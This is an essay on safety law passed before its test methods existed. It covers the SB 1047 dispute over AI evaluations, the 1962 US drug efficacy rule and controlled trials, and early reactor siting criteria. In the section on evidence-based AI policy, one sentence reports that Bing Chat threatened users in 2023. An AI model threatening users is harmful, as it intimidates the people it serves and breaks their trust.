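# Safety regulation introduced before its science was ready

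## The dispute over whether safety law must wait for the science

Safety regulation requires the makers of a product to limit the harm it causes. Enforcing it requires measuring things such as whether a drug works, what a crash does to a driver's chest, or how often a reactor's cooling might fail. Legislators have sometimes acted before scientists and engineers could make these measurements. The United States set requirements for drugs, nuclear reactors and cars when the methods for checking them were crude, disputed or little used, and the law on chemicals, cosmetics and aircraft software raises the same problem in other forms. Most recently, several American states and the European Union have placed safety duties on the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Critics have objected from the start that these duties depend on tests nobody yet has.

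Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, objected to California's SB 1047 because she thought the science was not ready for it. The bill would have required developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train to test them for the capability to cause catastrophic harm, and to take reasonable steps against any they found. In a letter of 7 August 2024 to Scott Wiener, the state senator who had introduced the bill, Lofgren wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She pointed out that the bill required firms to follow guidance from industry and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, that did not exist, and tied legal liability to it. She also noted that there were no standardized AI evaluations, which are structured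 tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or will do when someone tries to make it. Without them, she argued, no developer could establish with confidence that a model could cause a "critical harm", the bill's term for the disasters it covered. She called these "premature requirements based on underdeveloped science" and asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

Four days later, Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that the dangers were well documented, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves named help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models. NIST had not issued final guidance, but it had published a detailed draft, and the largest developers had already promised the White House and a summit in Seoul that they would run safety tests. The bill referred to outside standards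 instead of fixing its own test, so its requirements could change as the field matured. Wiener also stressed that SB 1047 was not approval regulation, under which nobody may sell a product until a regulator has accepted the required test results. He warned that if legislators waited until standards were completely clear, "the result will be to never enact any legislation at all".

Wiener's two examples, a draft on best practices and a promise to run tests, do not quite answer the objection, because neither is a test on which two laboratories would agree. Lofgren did not explain who would develop the missing tests, or why they would do it sooner without the bill.

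Specialists also disagreed. On the day of Lofgren's letter, Pillay and Booth (2024) reported in TIME that the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig had called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". Lofgren and seven other California Democrats repeated her objection in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill on 29 September. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* quotes his explanation, which concerns the bill's scope more than measurement. Newsom complained that the bill held large models to stringent standards even for basic functions, whether or not anyone used them in a risky setting, and better tests would not have resolved that complaint.

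In June 2026, Lofgren backed a different kind of legislation, a federal bill to establish by statute a centre that would measure the risks of advanced AI (Lofgren 2026, *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*). A law of that kind pays for the science that SB 1047 would have relied on.

### Evidence first, or law that produces evidence

Some writers turn Lofgren's complaint about one bill into a general rule. In *Assessing the State of AI Policy*, DeFranco and Biersmith (2024) hold that science informs any policy framework and that "the science always occurs first". Their example is the early railway. People feared that the speed of trains would cause mental unrest, and regulators considered six-foot walls along the tracks. The story is a fair warning that a rule can rest on a mistaken fear, but it is weak support for "always". The later law they cite as properly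 informed, the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, dealt mainly with what railroads charged rather than safety.

Five days before the veto, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Arora and 15 colleagues, took a more careful position. It argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard, since major legislation without a clear understanding of its target may do more harm than good. The researchers called current understanding "quite limited" and proposed improving it through studies of marginal risk (the danger AI adds to that of existing tools such as search engines), more transparency from developers, and an early-warning system built on laboratory tests and reports of real incidents. They also called for a blueprint that pairs possible conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm,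 with policy responses, so that people who disagree about how likely a danger is could still agree on what to do if it appears. The paper does not define "highly committal", which leaves it unclear which laws would have to meet the high standard.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answered that too high a standard of evidence can keep the evidence from ever appearing. They argue that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies disclose selectively. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft patched the product but never published a report on the failure. Researchers favour what is easy to measure, and many of them have worked for technology companies or received funding from them. A legislature that acts only on the evidence in hand will therefore neglect risks that nobody has had reason to study.

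Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that scientific ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to introduce process rules, which produce the missing information. They list fifteen candidates, including registration of models, internal and independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers (which Lofgren had also supported in SB 1047). They respond to complaints about the burden of this paperwork by arguing that it is far lighter than substantive regulation and that the leading developers have already publicly committed to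 much of it. Some also fear that disclosure will lead to harsher rules later, but Casper and colleagues argue that this will happen only if the information persuades policymakers that such rules are needed.

Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues find the same tone in present calls for evidence. They add that five of the seventeen signatories of the 2024 statement had industry ties that the statement did not disclose. A conflict of interest is a reason to read an argument closely, but it does not refute the argument. The tobacco comparison also has little bearing on a danger for which no one has a working test, because the tobacco industry disputed and obscured evidence that already existed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that medical researchers had robust evidence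 linking smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and that the companies' own research confirmed the harm.

That California report, which Newsom requested in the month of the veto, brought the two camps closer. Its co-leads, lead writers and senior advisers included five signatories of the 2024 statement. They now recommended "evidence-generating policy", such as requiring disclosures and the reporting of harmful incidents, and counted modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm. More recently, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described an "evidence dilemma" but did not recommend a way out: policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

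There is still disagreement over which rules count as process and which as substance. SB 1047 contained both kinds of rule that Casper and colleagues distinguish. Its duty to test is a process rule, while its duty to reduce whatever danger the test reveals, backed by liability, is much closer to a substantive one. Even a pure process rule can run into Lofgren's difficulty. If a law requires developers to assess a risk that they have no way of assessing, they may invent a method, borrow one from another field, or submit paperwork without a meaningful assessment.

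### What "the science" can mean

People in this dispute use "the science" for at least three different things, and Lofgren's letter touches on all of them.

One kind of knowledge is that a harm exists. Lofgren was referring to this kind when she wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. It usually comes from seeing people get hurt, as with cigarettes, but it can also come from theory. Bommasani and colleagues write in the California report that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm.

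Another is a *test method*, a specified procedure and instrument that turns a product's behaviour into a result others can reproduce. Lofgren was referring to this gap when she wrote of missing standardized evaluations. People can know about a harm without having a method to test for it. They knew that boiling water scalds long before they had thermometers that agreed with one another. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how instrument-makers learned from diverging readings how much depended on a reliable liquid. It requires a measuring instrument to give results that are consistent and that still hold outside the laboratory. A test can be consistent without being relevant. Casper and colleagues cite a systematic study which found that many benchmarks intended to measure the harmlessness of AI systems mostly reflected the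 systems' general capabilities.

The remaining sense is *risk assessment*, an estimate of how likely a harm is and how large it would be. Lofgren relied on this sense when she considered whether the dangers of openly released models might justify the bill's precautions and concluded that "current evidence suggests otherwise". Such an estimate does not always need a test method. An insurer can use claims records to estimate how often kitchens catch fire without having a test for any particular toaster. Estimation is much harder where there are no records. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2002), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, contrast factory smoke, which a monitor in the chimney can measure continuously, with rare catastrophes such as reactor accidents, whose likelihood regulators can only predict. A short run of successes is a poor guide to the risk of such a catastrophe. The space shuttle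 Challenger flew nine times before the launch that destroyed it in 1986, but a shuttle with a 28 per cent chance of disaster on every flight would still get through nine flights about one time in twenty. Some scholars reject probability estimates altogether for the most extreme AI scenarios. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, hold that estimating the probability is "not meaningful" because no past data exist to calibrate it.

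### Kinds of rule, and who has to prove what

How much a missing measurement matters depends on the kind of rule. A *performance standard* sets the result a product must achieve and leaves the design to the maker. The rule for child-resistant aspirin bottles, for example, concerns whether a child can open the bottle, and the manufacturer chooses the cap. How well such a rule works depends on its test. Cary Coglianese recounts in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) that the early bottles were also hard for adults to open, that many adults then left them open, and that regulators didn't require bottles adults could manage until years later.

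A *technology-forcing rule* requires a level of safety that existing products cannot yet reach. One such rule led to the catalytic converter in cars. According to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), Congress demanded in 1970 that new cars emit 90 per cent less of three pollutants by 1975, although it was not yet clear how manufacturers could do this. Congress later extended the deadline, and manufacturers introduced one type of catalyst in 1975 and a better one in 1981. Engineers in 1970 could already measure exhaust, but a *method-forcing rule*, by analogy, requires proof that existing test methods cannot yet supply. For example, a town might let bakers label a cake "nut-free" only if a laboratory proved that it contained no trace of nut, at a time when no laboratory could detect very small traces. A baker might know how to make such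 a cake but be unable to prove that it was free of nuts.

The baker's fate depends on the *burden of proof*, meaning whether the maker or the regulator must produce the evidence, and who loses if there is none. American law has used both arrangements. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, has contrasted drugs and pesticides, whose producers must give the government enough information to demonstrate safety, with industrial chemicals, for which a 1976 law left the burden with the regulator. When there is no test for safety, a product stays on sale if the regulator carries the burden. If the maker carries it, the product stays off the market, so the maker has a strong reason to find a test.

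The strong precautionary principle is lawyers' term for a general preference for placing the burden of proof on firms. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends it because it makes clear to firms that they must research the dangers of their products. Cass Sunstein, the best known of those critics, considers it paralysing. Some scholars now want to extend the principle to AI. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state policy, suggests that promoters of the technology should have to show that its benefits justify its spread.

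An *interim rule*, a middle course between a full demand for proof and no rule at all, is a conservative or procedural requirement that a regulator uses while no adequate measurement exists. A doctor takes the same approach by telling a patient to avoid all nuts until the allergy results arrive.

### When a law can take credit for a science

A sequence of dates cannot settle whether safety mandates produce the methods they lack, because methods often improve for reasons unrelated to legislation. To show that a law caused a test method to be developed, one needs to establish four things.

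1. Before the law, the method was absent or unused. The second possibility matters, because a technique can sit in journals for decades until somebody has to apply it.
2. The method appeared, or came into regular use, after the law.
3. A traceable channel connects the two, such as money, staff, a deadline or a court order.
4. No outside cause explains the change better. Cheaper computers, a military programme or research in another country might have produced the method anyway.

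Checking these conditions can show that a plausible account is wrong. Weidinger and colleagues credit a 1938 law with creating the US Food and Drug Administration, and describe how Harvey Wiley and a team there developed ways to identify poisonous ingredients, including several years of experiments on volunteers known as the Poison Squad. But Wiley began those experiments in 1902, as chief chemist of the Department of Agriculture, and died in 1930, eight years before that law. Public money paid for the work, but no general federal food and drug law yet existed to require it. Congress passed the first one in 1906, helped by the publicity around Wiley's volunteers.

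## The 1962 US drug efficacy requirement and the controlled trial

Under the 1906 law, a manufacturer could sell a medicine without giving the government any information about it. Officials who thought the label was false had to prove it in court, and from 1912 they also had to prove that the seller meant to defraud. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* describes a 1930s case in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seized Banbar, a diabetes "cure" that contained milk sugar and horsetail. The seller produced letters from grateful customers, and the government matched some of them with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The seller still won, because the letters suggested that he had believed in his product.

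Congress shifted the burden of proof to drug makers in 1938, after a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, a useful drug against infections, in a poisonous relative of antifreeze. Nobody had tested the mixture for safety, and no law required a test. The mixture killed 107 people, many of them children, according to *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006). The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required the maker of a new drug to show the FDA that it was safe, using "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", but did not list the methods. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, extendable to 180, the company could begin selling the drug.

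The Act did not require a drug to work. FDA reviewers could still reject a worthless cancer remedy as unsafe, reasoning that any danger needs some benefit to offset it, but they had no general power to demand proof of benefit. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc* (1973) describes an example. The FDA told the makers of Lutrexin, a drug for premature labour and threatened miscarriage, that their studies were too poorly controlled to support their claims, but then let the drug go on sale because the Act required only that it be safe.

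### How a controlled trial isolates a drug's effect

To judge whether a drug works, a doctor needs to know what would have happened to the same patients without it. Many illnesses improve on their own or come and go, and patients often feel better simply because somebody is treating them. *Cardiovascular Drugs* (Freis, 1970) describes a study of long-acting pills for angina, the chest pain of heart disease. Half of the patients who took a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient, reported fewer attacks over the first two to four months, and none of the long-acting pills did better than the placebo. A doctor who had given the placebo patients a new drug instead would probably have credited it with their improvement.

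Researchers avoid this mistake by giving the drug to some patients and comparing them with a *control group* of patients who have the same illness but receive a placebo, an established treatment or no treatment. Natural recovery occurs in both groups, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

The comparison is still unfair if one group was healthier at the start, and doctors tend to pick their healthier patients for an experimental treatment. *Randomization* prevents this by assigning patients with a coin toss or a list of random numbers, which on average balances the groups for age, severity of disease, and traits that nobody has thought to measure. *Blinding* keeps patients from knowing which pill they are taking, so their hopes affect both groups alike. In a double-blind trial, the doctors who assess the patients do not know either, so they cannot favour the drug when they judge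 a doubtful case.

Chance can still make the groups differ, but randomization lets researchers calculate how likely a given difference would be by chance alone. Suppose 20 patients enter a trial, ten in each group, and eight recover on the drug but only three on the placebo. If the drug did nothing, the same 11 people would have recovered whichever pill they took, and chance put eight of them in the drug group. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten patients out of 20, and 6,446 of those put at least eight of the 11 in the drug group. A useless drug would therefore do at least this well about 3.5 per cent of the time. This calculation is valid only if every choice of ten was equally likely, which randomization ensures. The statistician Ronald Fisher made the general argument for random allocation in a 1935 book.

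### Known to researchers, seldom used by firms

Researchers had tried the parts of this design separately for decades. *A Brief History of the Randomized Controlled Trial* (Meldrum, 2000) describes how Johannes Fibiger studied 484 diphtheria patients in Copenhagen in 1898, giving serum to those who arrived on alternate days and usual care to the rest. An American team later tossed a coin to decide which of two matched groups of tuberculosis patients would receive a gold compound. In the 1930s, Harry Gold of Cornell University developed double-blind tests of angina drugs. One of his colleagues said the idea came from the blindfold tests in advertisements for Old Gold cigarettes.

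Three trials of the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis showed what difference the full design made. The US Veterans Administration began first, in 1946. To attract enough patients, it gave up on an untreated control group and used past cases for comparison. It also could not get its doctors to follow the agreed plan, and the results did not settle whether the drug worked. Britain's Medical Research Council used random numbers to assign 107 patients to streptomycin or a control group, and the specialists who read the X-rays did not know which patients had received the drug. The patients did know, because the researchers did not want to give anyone dummy injections. Austin Bradford Hill, the council's statistician, had doubted in 1937 that random allocation was ethical, but he accepted it for this trial because Britain had too little streptomycin to treat everybody. The trial's report,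 published in 1948, showed that the drug was effective. A third trial, by the US Public Health Service, reached the same result, and its doctors had to follow the plan to receive funding.

In 1954 the test of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine introduced the public to the method. In 33 states the organizers compared vaccinated schoolchildren with unvaccinated ones, but 11 states agreed to a randomized, blinded comparison with a placebo. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the Veterans Administration and several charities sponsored other randomized trials during the 1950s. By the end of the decade, Meldrum writes, the randomized trial was the standard for judging treatments, "at least within the literature".

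Drug companies were introducing more than 400 products a year, and they mostly worked differently. William Goodrich, later the FDA's chief counsel, recalled that company physicians gave samples to local doctors and collected their opinions. A typical reply, he said, was "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine." Practice outside industry also lagged behind the journals. Junod cites an expert who estimated in 1951 that 45 per cent of clinical trials had no control group.

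### The hearings, thalidomide and the law

Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, opened hearings on the drug industry in December 1959 because he thought its prices were too high. The companies replied that research was expensive and mostly failed, so the senators asked what the research consisted of. A former medical director of the drug company Squibb agreed that failure was normal in research, but complained that the companies "market so many of their failures". Louis Lasagna, a clinical pharmacologist, testified that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find".

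Kefauver introduced a bill in April 1961. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and the White House did not support it at first. In the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the agency's historian John Swann explains how the thalidomide case got it passed. An American firm had applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already available in Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, found its evidence closer to testimonials than to clinical data and returned it within the 60 days allowed for review. She then resisted pressure from the company for more than a year. Late in 1961 a German paediatrician and an Australian gynaecologist independently linked the drug to babies born with stunted or missing limbs. Kefauver's staff leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal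 to the *Washington Post*, which printed it on the front page in July 1962. Both houses of Congress passed the bill unanimously on 2 October, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later.

Thalidomide was a poor argument for an efficacy rule, because it seemed to work well as a sedative and the 1938 safety law had kept it off the American market. Most of the harm in the United States came through a gap in the rules on experimental drugs. The firm had sent thalidomide to about 1,200 doctors, supposedly for research, and many patients did not know they were taking an unapproved drug. According to the FDA, 17 affected babies were born in the country, about ten of them to mothers who had received these samples. The new law closed the gap by requiring researchers to get informed consent from their subjects. The efficacy rule came from the hearings, and it passed because the disaster had made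 it certain that Congress would enact some drug law.

The law, known as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, directed the FDA to refuse any new drug that lacked "substantial evidence" of the effect its label promised. It defined such evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, including studies in patients, from which experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug would have that effect under the conditions on the label. A company also now needed the FDA's positive approval, whereas an application had previously taken effect automatically if the agency stayed silent. These changes created full approval regulation, which Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell have since examined as a possible model for AI.

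The standard was low in some respects. A new drug did not have to be better than older ones, and a former FDA chief counsel placed "substantial evidence" somewhere between a scintilla and a preponderance. The standard was more demanding about the kind of study required, but Congress did not define what made a study adequate or well controlled. The Act set no number of studies and no limit on the role of chance, and it did not mention randomization or placebos. Legislators had some idea of what they were asking for, because witnesses had told Congress that a well-controlled study needed at least a control group, random allocation and safeguards against bias. The wording was a late compromise, and Junod cites an account of the negotiations in which the industry did not grasp its importance. A government lawyer did, and remarked that it "gives us all kinds of power", especially the word "adequate".

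### Eight years without a definition

The FDA began with how trials were conducted. It had proposed rules on experimental drugs in August 1962, before the amendments passed, and put them into force in 1963. Before giving a drug to anyone, a company now had to send the agency its animal results, manufacturing details and plan for the first human study. The rules also described the trial phases that companies still follow. Phase I looks at safety and dose, usually in 20 to 80 people. Phase II is the first controlled test of whether the drug works, in up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III extends the test to several hundred or several thousand.

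These rules let the FDA see the plan for a trial before it began, but for some years the agency did little to improve those plans. Junod describes companies as more or less on their own. They learned what was inadequate from the letters rejecting their applications. FDA staff feared that if they helped design a trial, they could not judge its results neutrally.

Older drugs were a larger problem, because the efficacy rule applied to them too after a two-year grace period. The FDA had allowed 9,457 applications to take effect between 1938 and 1962, and about 4,000 of the drugs were still on sale. In 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to review them. The National Academies' *The Drug Efficacy Study 1966-1969* (2013) describes 180 specialists in 30 panels, who drew on evidence from the manufacturers, the FDA's files and the medical literature. They judged each claim for a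 drug separately, which meant tens of thousands of decisions. The ratings ran from "effective" through "probably effective" and "possibly effective" to "ineffective". Further categories covered drugs that worked but had some other drawback, and mixtures whose ingredients added nothing to one another.

The panels had to apply a standard of evidence that hardly any of the drugs had been developed to meet. Freis, who chaired one of the two panels on heart and circulation drugs, wrote that well-designed controlled trials were "nonexistent in several categories". Many of the roughly 300 products were supported by a handful of testimonials. He called the documentation for other heart drugs, including several that lower blood pressure, good or excellent, and concluded that drugs could be properly assessed when people took enough interest. His examples suggest that trials were scarce more because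 there was little demand for them than because researchers didn't know how to run them.

Where trials were missing, the panels relied on their own clinical experience and the consensus of their colleagues. In effect, the government's interim rule was to apply the efficacy standard to thousands of drugs through expert opinion, the kind of evidence the standard was supposed to replace. Mintz (1969), in *FDA and Panalba*, reported the outcome for what were then 80 per cent of the medicines Americans used. For a significant proportion of them, the manufacturers could not support one or more claims with substantial evidence. The FDA later removed more than 1,000 drugs and combinations. That total cannot be used to calculate a failure rate for the reviewed drugs, because the agency also applied the findings to thousands of copies that had never gone through an application.

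### Panalba and the definition

Upjohn, a drug company in Michigan, forced the FDA to define a well-controlled study. Its product Panalba combined two antibiotics, tetracycline and novobiocin. The panels concluded that the combination was ineffective for every use on its label, and novobiocin could cause rashes and liver disorders. When the FDA tried to withdraw Panalba in 1969, Upjohn obtained a court injunction. Other companies could do the same, so the agency might have to hold a formal hearing for every drug it wanted to remove.

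On 19 September 1969 the FDA issued a new order against Panalba and, on the same day, rules that defined an adequate and well-controlled investigation. A federal court in Delaware objected that the agency had not let the industry comment first, and the FDA issued the rules again in May 1970. A study needed a written plan with a clear objective, a sound method of selecting patients, steps to reduce bias and a suitable statistical analysis. It also had to compare the drug with a placebo, no treatment, another active drug, or the known history of the disease in earlier patients. Uncontrolled studies could support other evidence but could not establish a claim on their own, and the FDA would not consider isolated case reports. A company that wanted a hearing had to offer evidence of this quality, with positive results from at least two studies.

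Under this definition, a company did not always need a placebo. It also did not always need to assign patients at random, since the rules accepted comparisons with past patients. Swann summarizes the law as leading to randomized, double-blind trials, which is a fair account of later practice, but the 1970 text was considerably looser.

Upjohn argued that experience had already proved its drug Panalba. *The Upjohn Company, Petitioner, v. Robert H. Finch* (1970), the Sixth Circuit's federal appeal decision on the drug, lists the company's evidence: 23,000 doctors prescribed it regularly, and patients had taken more than 750 million doses since 1957. Upjohn also submitted 54 documents, many of them testimonials. The FDA could identify only three partly controlled studies in the company's evidence, two of them on Panalba. The judges held that commercial success and wide acceptance by doctors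 alone did not meet the statutory standard. They also held that Upjohn had no right to a full hearing without suitable studies, since cross-examining witnesses could not fix the flaws in poor studies.

The Supreme Court approved the same approach in 1973, in a case about the drug Lutrexin. Its maker had defended the drug with a list of publications, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. The Court ruled that the FDA could refuse a hearing to a company whose evidence plainly failed to meet the regulation, but it allowed Lutrexin's maker a hearing on whether its evidence was good enough. It also ruled that a drug could not escape review on the ground that experts generally recognized it as effective, unless their consensus rested on substantial evidence.

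The FDA had its definition and the courts' support, but dealing with all the old drugs has taken far longer. Its page *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision dated 27 May 2026, on tablets that combine oestrogen and androgen. Several cases are still open, and the drugs concerned may stay on the market in the meantime. One of them is extended-release oral nitroglycerin, from the family of long-acting angina drugs for which Freis's panel could find no conclusive trial.

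### How much of the method came from the law

Trials submitted to the FDA did improve, although the evidence for this is mostly testimony. Robert Temple, who joined the agency in 1972, recalled that most of the old studies were "inadequate beyond belief". Many had no written plan, and almost none had a statistical plan. Soon afterwards, he said, everyone came to accept that researchers should decide before a trial what to measure and how to analyse the result. Meldrum credits the 1970 rules with creating "a clinical trial industry" in the United States. Drug companies fought the rules, lost, and then spent heavily to meet them. She says the workload of biostatisticians in medical schools doubled. Neither she nor Junod gives a later figure to compare with the 45 per cent of 1951. Temple and Junod both worked for the FDA, so Meldrum's agreement on the main point is useful.

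This history can also be told with the FDA in a minor role. Universities and public research bodies had developed the controlled trial and shown that it worked. By Junod's figures, public and private funding for American medical and scientific research rose from $161 million in 1950 to more than $2.5 billion in 1968. She accepts that specialists at the NIH and the Veterans Administration knew more about good trials in the early 1960s than the FDA did. She also reports that the first draft of the definition is credited to William Beaver, a clinical pharmacologist at Georgetown University. The Supreme Court regarded the rules as an expression of well-established scientific principles, which implies that the FDA had not invented those principles.

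The National Cancer Institute, an academic institution within the NIH, fits this account only partly, because it had expertise and money but did not always choose the controlled trial when it was free to. It sponsored a 12-year randomized trial which showed that removing only the tumour and nearby lymph nodes gave women with early breast cancer as good a chance of survival as removing the whole breast. But in the 1970s, Meldrum writes, doctors in the chemotherapy trials it supervised routinely departed from the standard design and gave the most promising drugs to every patient, without a control group. A joint task force of the institute and the FDA concluded in 1982 that such compromises were necessary for good care.

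Academic medicine explains why the controlled trial existed by 1962, but not why companies kept submitting testimonials for more than a decade after the streptomycin trials and then changed once the FDA had a definition it could enforce. The requirement's influence can be traced here, because a company without controlled studies could lose a major product, as Upjohn lost its antibiotic combinations, which earned it $30 million a year. Experience abroad loosely supports this explanation. In Britain, the Medical Research Council spread the method by drawing groups of doctors into its own trials, and Richard Doll of Oxford University recalled that randomization took many years to become normal. A 1978 German law required testing before sale but did not specify randomization or blinding, and German authorities continued to rely more on medical consensus.

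The law also led researchers to work out procedures that had not existed in 1962. Measuring angina, for example, required more than a general trial design, because angina varies from month to month and some patients confuse it with anxiety. Freis proposed that several clinics pool their patients, give them all a placebo for some months to establish a baseline before random assignment, and then have them record each attack and each emergency tablet on a daily card. The National Academy of Sciences' *Drug Efficacy Study* (1969), the final report of the review, contains panel statements on how to evaluate angina drugs and drugs against vomiting. By the late 1970s the FDA was working with outside advisers and industry on nearly 30 guidelines for particular classes of drug, including those for ulcers and depression. Animal testing also became more uniform. The 1962 law did not prescribe any animal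 studies, but within a few years companies were running a fairly standard set before human trials.

These guidelines are specific enough to count as test methods. The 1962 law therefore only partly forced the development of new methods. Researchers already had the general design that the law made companies use, but specialists had to write the missing detailed versions in response to it.

### The cost in new drugs

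Controlled trials are expensive and slow, and critics soon asked what the country was losing because of the requirement. The best-known answer came from the economist Sam Peltzman in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1973. Using figures from before the amendments, he related the number of new chemical entities (drugs whose active ingredient was new to the American market) introduced each year to the size of the drug market, and used that relationship to estimate how many would have appeared without the law. He estimated about 40 a year for the rest of the 1960s, while companies introduced about 16, and he attributed the difference to the amendments. He also looked at how sales of new drugs held up as doctors gained experience with them, and found little sign that the drugs introduced before 1962 had been less effective. He concluded that consumers had lost more from the missing drugs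 than they had gained from avoiding bad ones.

The projection is weak because it counts the effects of anything else that changed after 1962 as effects of the law. The number of new drugs had already begun to fall around 1960, and thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law. A simple count also gives a minor variant of an existing drug the same weight as a breakthrough. In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tried to separate the causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof of efficacy in the 1960s. They found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States over the decade and about threefold in Britain. Much of the decline therefore had causes other than American law, although the decline was larger in the United States.

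Another problem with Peltzman's sales test is that it assumes doctors learn from experience which drugs work, yet Panalba had held its market for 12 years with very little evidence that it worked. His estimate of the fall in new drugs is more persuasive than his claim that the drugs lost were as good as those that remained. If the law caused even half of that fall, that is also evidence against the view that the FDA merely endorsed what medicine was already doing, because a rule that requires studies companies already run should have little effect on how many new drugs they introduce.

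The expense fell hardest on drugs for rare diseases, whose sales could not cover the cost of the trials. *Orphans in the Market* traces the idea of the "orphan" drug to the regulatory changes that followed 1962. In 1983, Congress responded with tax credits for clinical research on such drugs and seven years of exclusive sales. Under rules it adopted in 1992, the FDA can also approve drugs for some serious diseases earlier, based on a sign such as a shrinking tumour, provided that the company goes on to verify a real benefit to patients.

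## US reactor licensing and the calculation of accident risk

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to build and run reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency that both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Before the AEC let a reactor operate, it had to find that operation would "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define adequate protection in the Act, whereas in the 1962 drug law it at least named the kind of study that would count as proof. Nobody could calculate how likely a serious reactor accident was.

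A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms. The fragments, known as fission products, are highly radioactive and keep giving off heat after the reactor shuts down. If the cooling water escapes and nothing replaces it, the fuel can melt and release the fission products. Engineers could estimate very roughly how much harm a release of a given size would do, but not how often one would happen, because there were few reactors and little record of how often their parts failed. DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues (1962) conceded in *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites*, a paper for the AEC, that nobody could yet predict with confidence how often a plant's safety features would malfunction.

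### Distance, a worst case and several barriers

The AEC's first interim rule was distance. In 1950 its safety advisers, a committee under the physicist Edward Teller, proposed that nobody should live within a certain radius of a reactor. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a history written for the AEC's successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives their formula:

radius in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

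The 250-megawatt B reactor at Hanford, the government's plutonium works in Washington State, needed an empty circle five miles in radius. A large modern plant that supplies 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, or three million kilowatts. The square root of three million is about 1,732, and dividing that by 100 gives a radius of 17.3 miles. The empty circle would cover about 940 square miles, three times the land area of New York City.

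Teller's committee defended this caution by writing that "in our present state of knowledge" it could not recommend letting people live any closer. But even at Hanford, a large and isolated government site, the formula's circles extended beyond the site's edge. The committee then asked General Electric (GE), which ran Hanford, for "foolproof" safety devices, but GE never found any.

Electricity companies wanted to build near their customers, and they enclosed their reactors in a containment building, a strong and nearly airtight shell. The AEC could then narrow its question to how far away people must live if the fuel melts but the building holds. To answer it, an applicant imagined a *maximum credible accident*, the worst that experts considered believable. For a water-cooled reactor, this was usually a complete break in a main coolant pipe, followed by melting of the fuel.

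DiNunno and colleagues set out a calculation that assumed the melting fuel would release into the building all of its radioactive noble gases, half of its iodine and similar elements, and 1 per cent of its solids. Half of the released iodine would stick to surfaces inside, leaving a quarter of the reactor's iodine in the air. The building would leak 0.1 per cent of its air a day, so about one part in 48,000 of the reactor's iodine would escape in the first two hours. The applicant then used the local weather to calculate the dose to somebody downwind.

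The Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria*, issued in April 1962, used those doses to set distances around a plant. A person who stood at the edge of the plant's exclusion area for the first two hours of an accident could receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body, or 300 rem to the thyroid, where iodine collects. The rem is a unit of radiation dose. By a contemporary estimate, people received about four rem from natural sources during their reproductive lifetime. A zone with few enough residents to evacuate or shelter had to surround the exclusion area. The same dose limits applied at this zone's outer edge, but over the whole time the radioactive cloud took to pass. The nearest town of more than about 25,000 people had to be at least a third further from the reactor than that edge.

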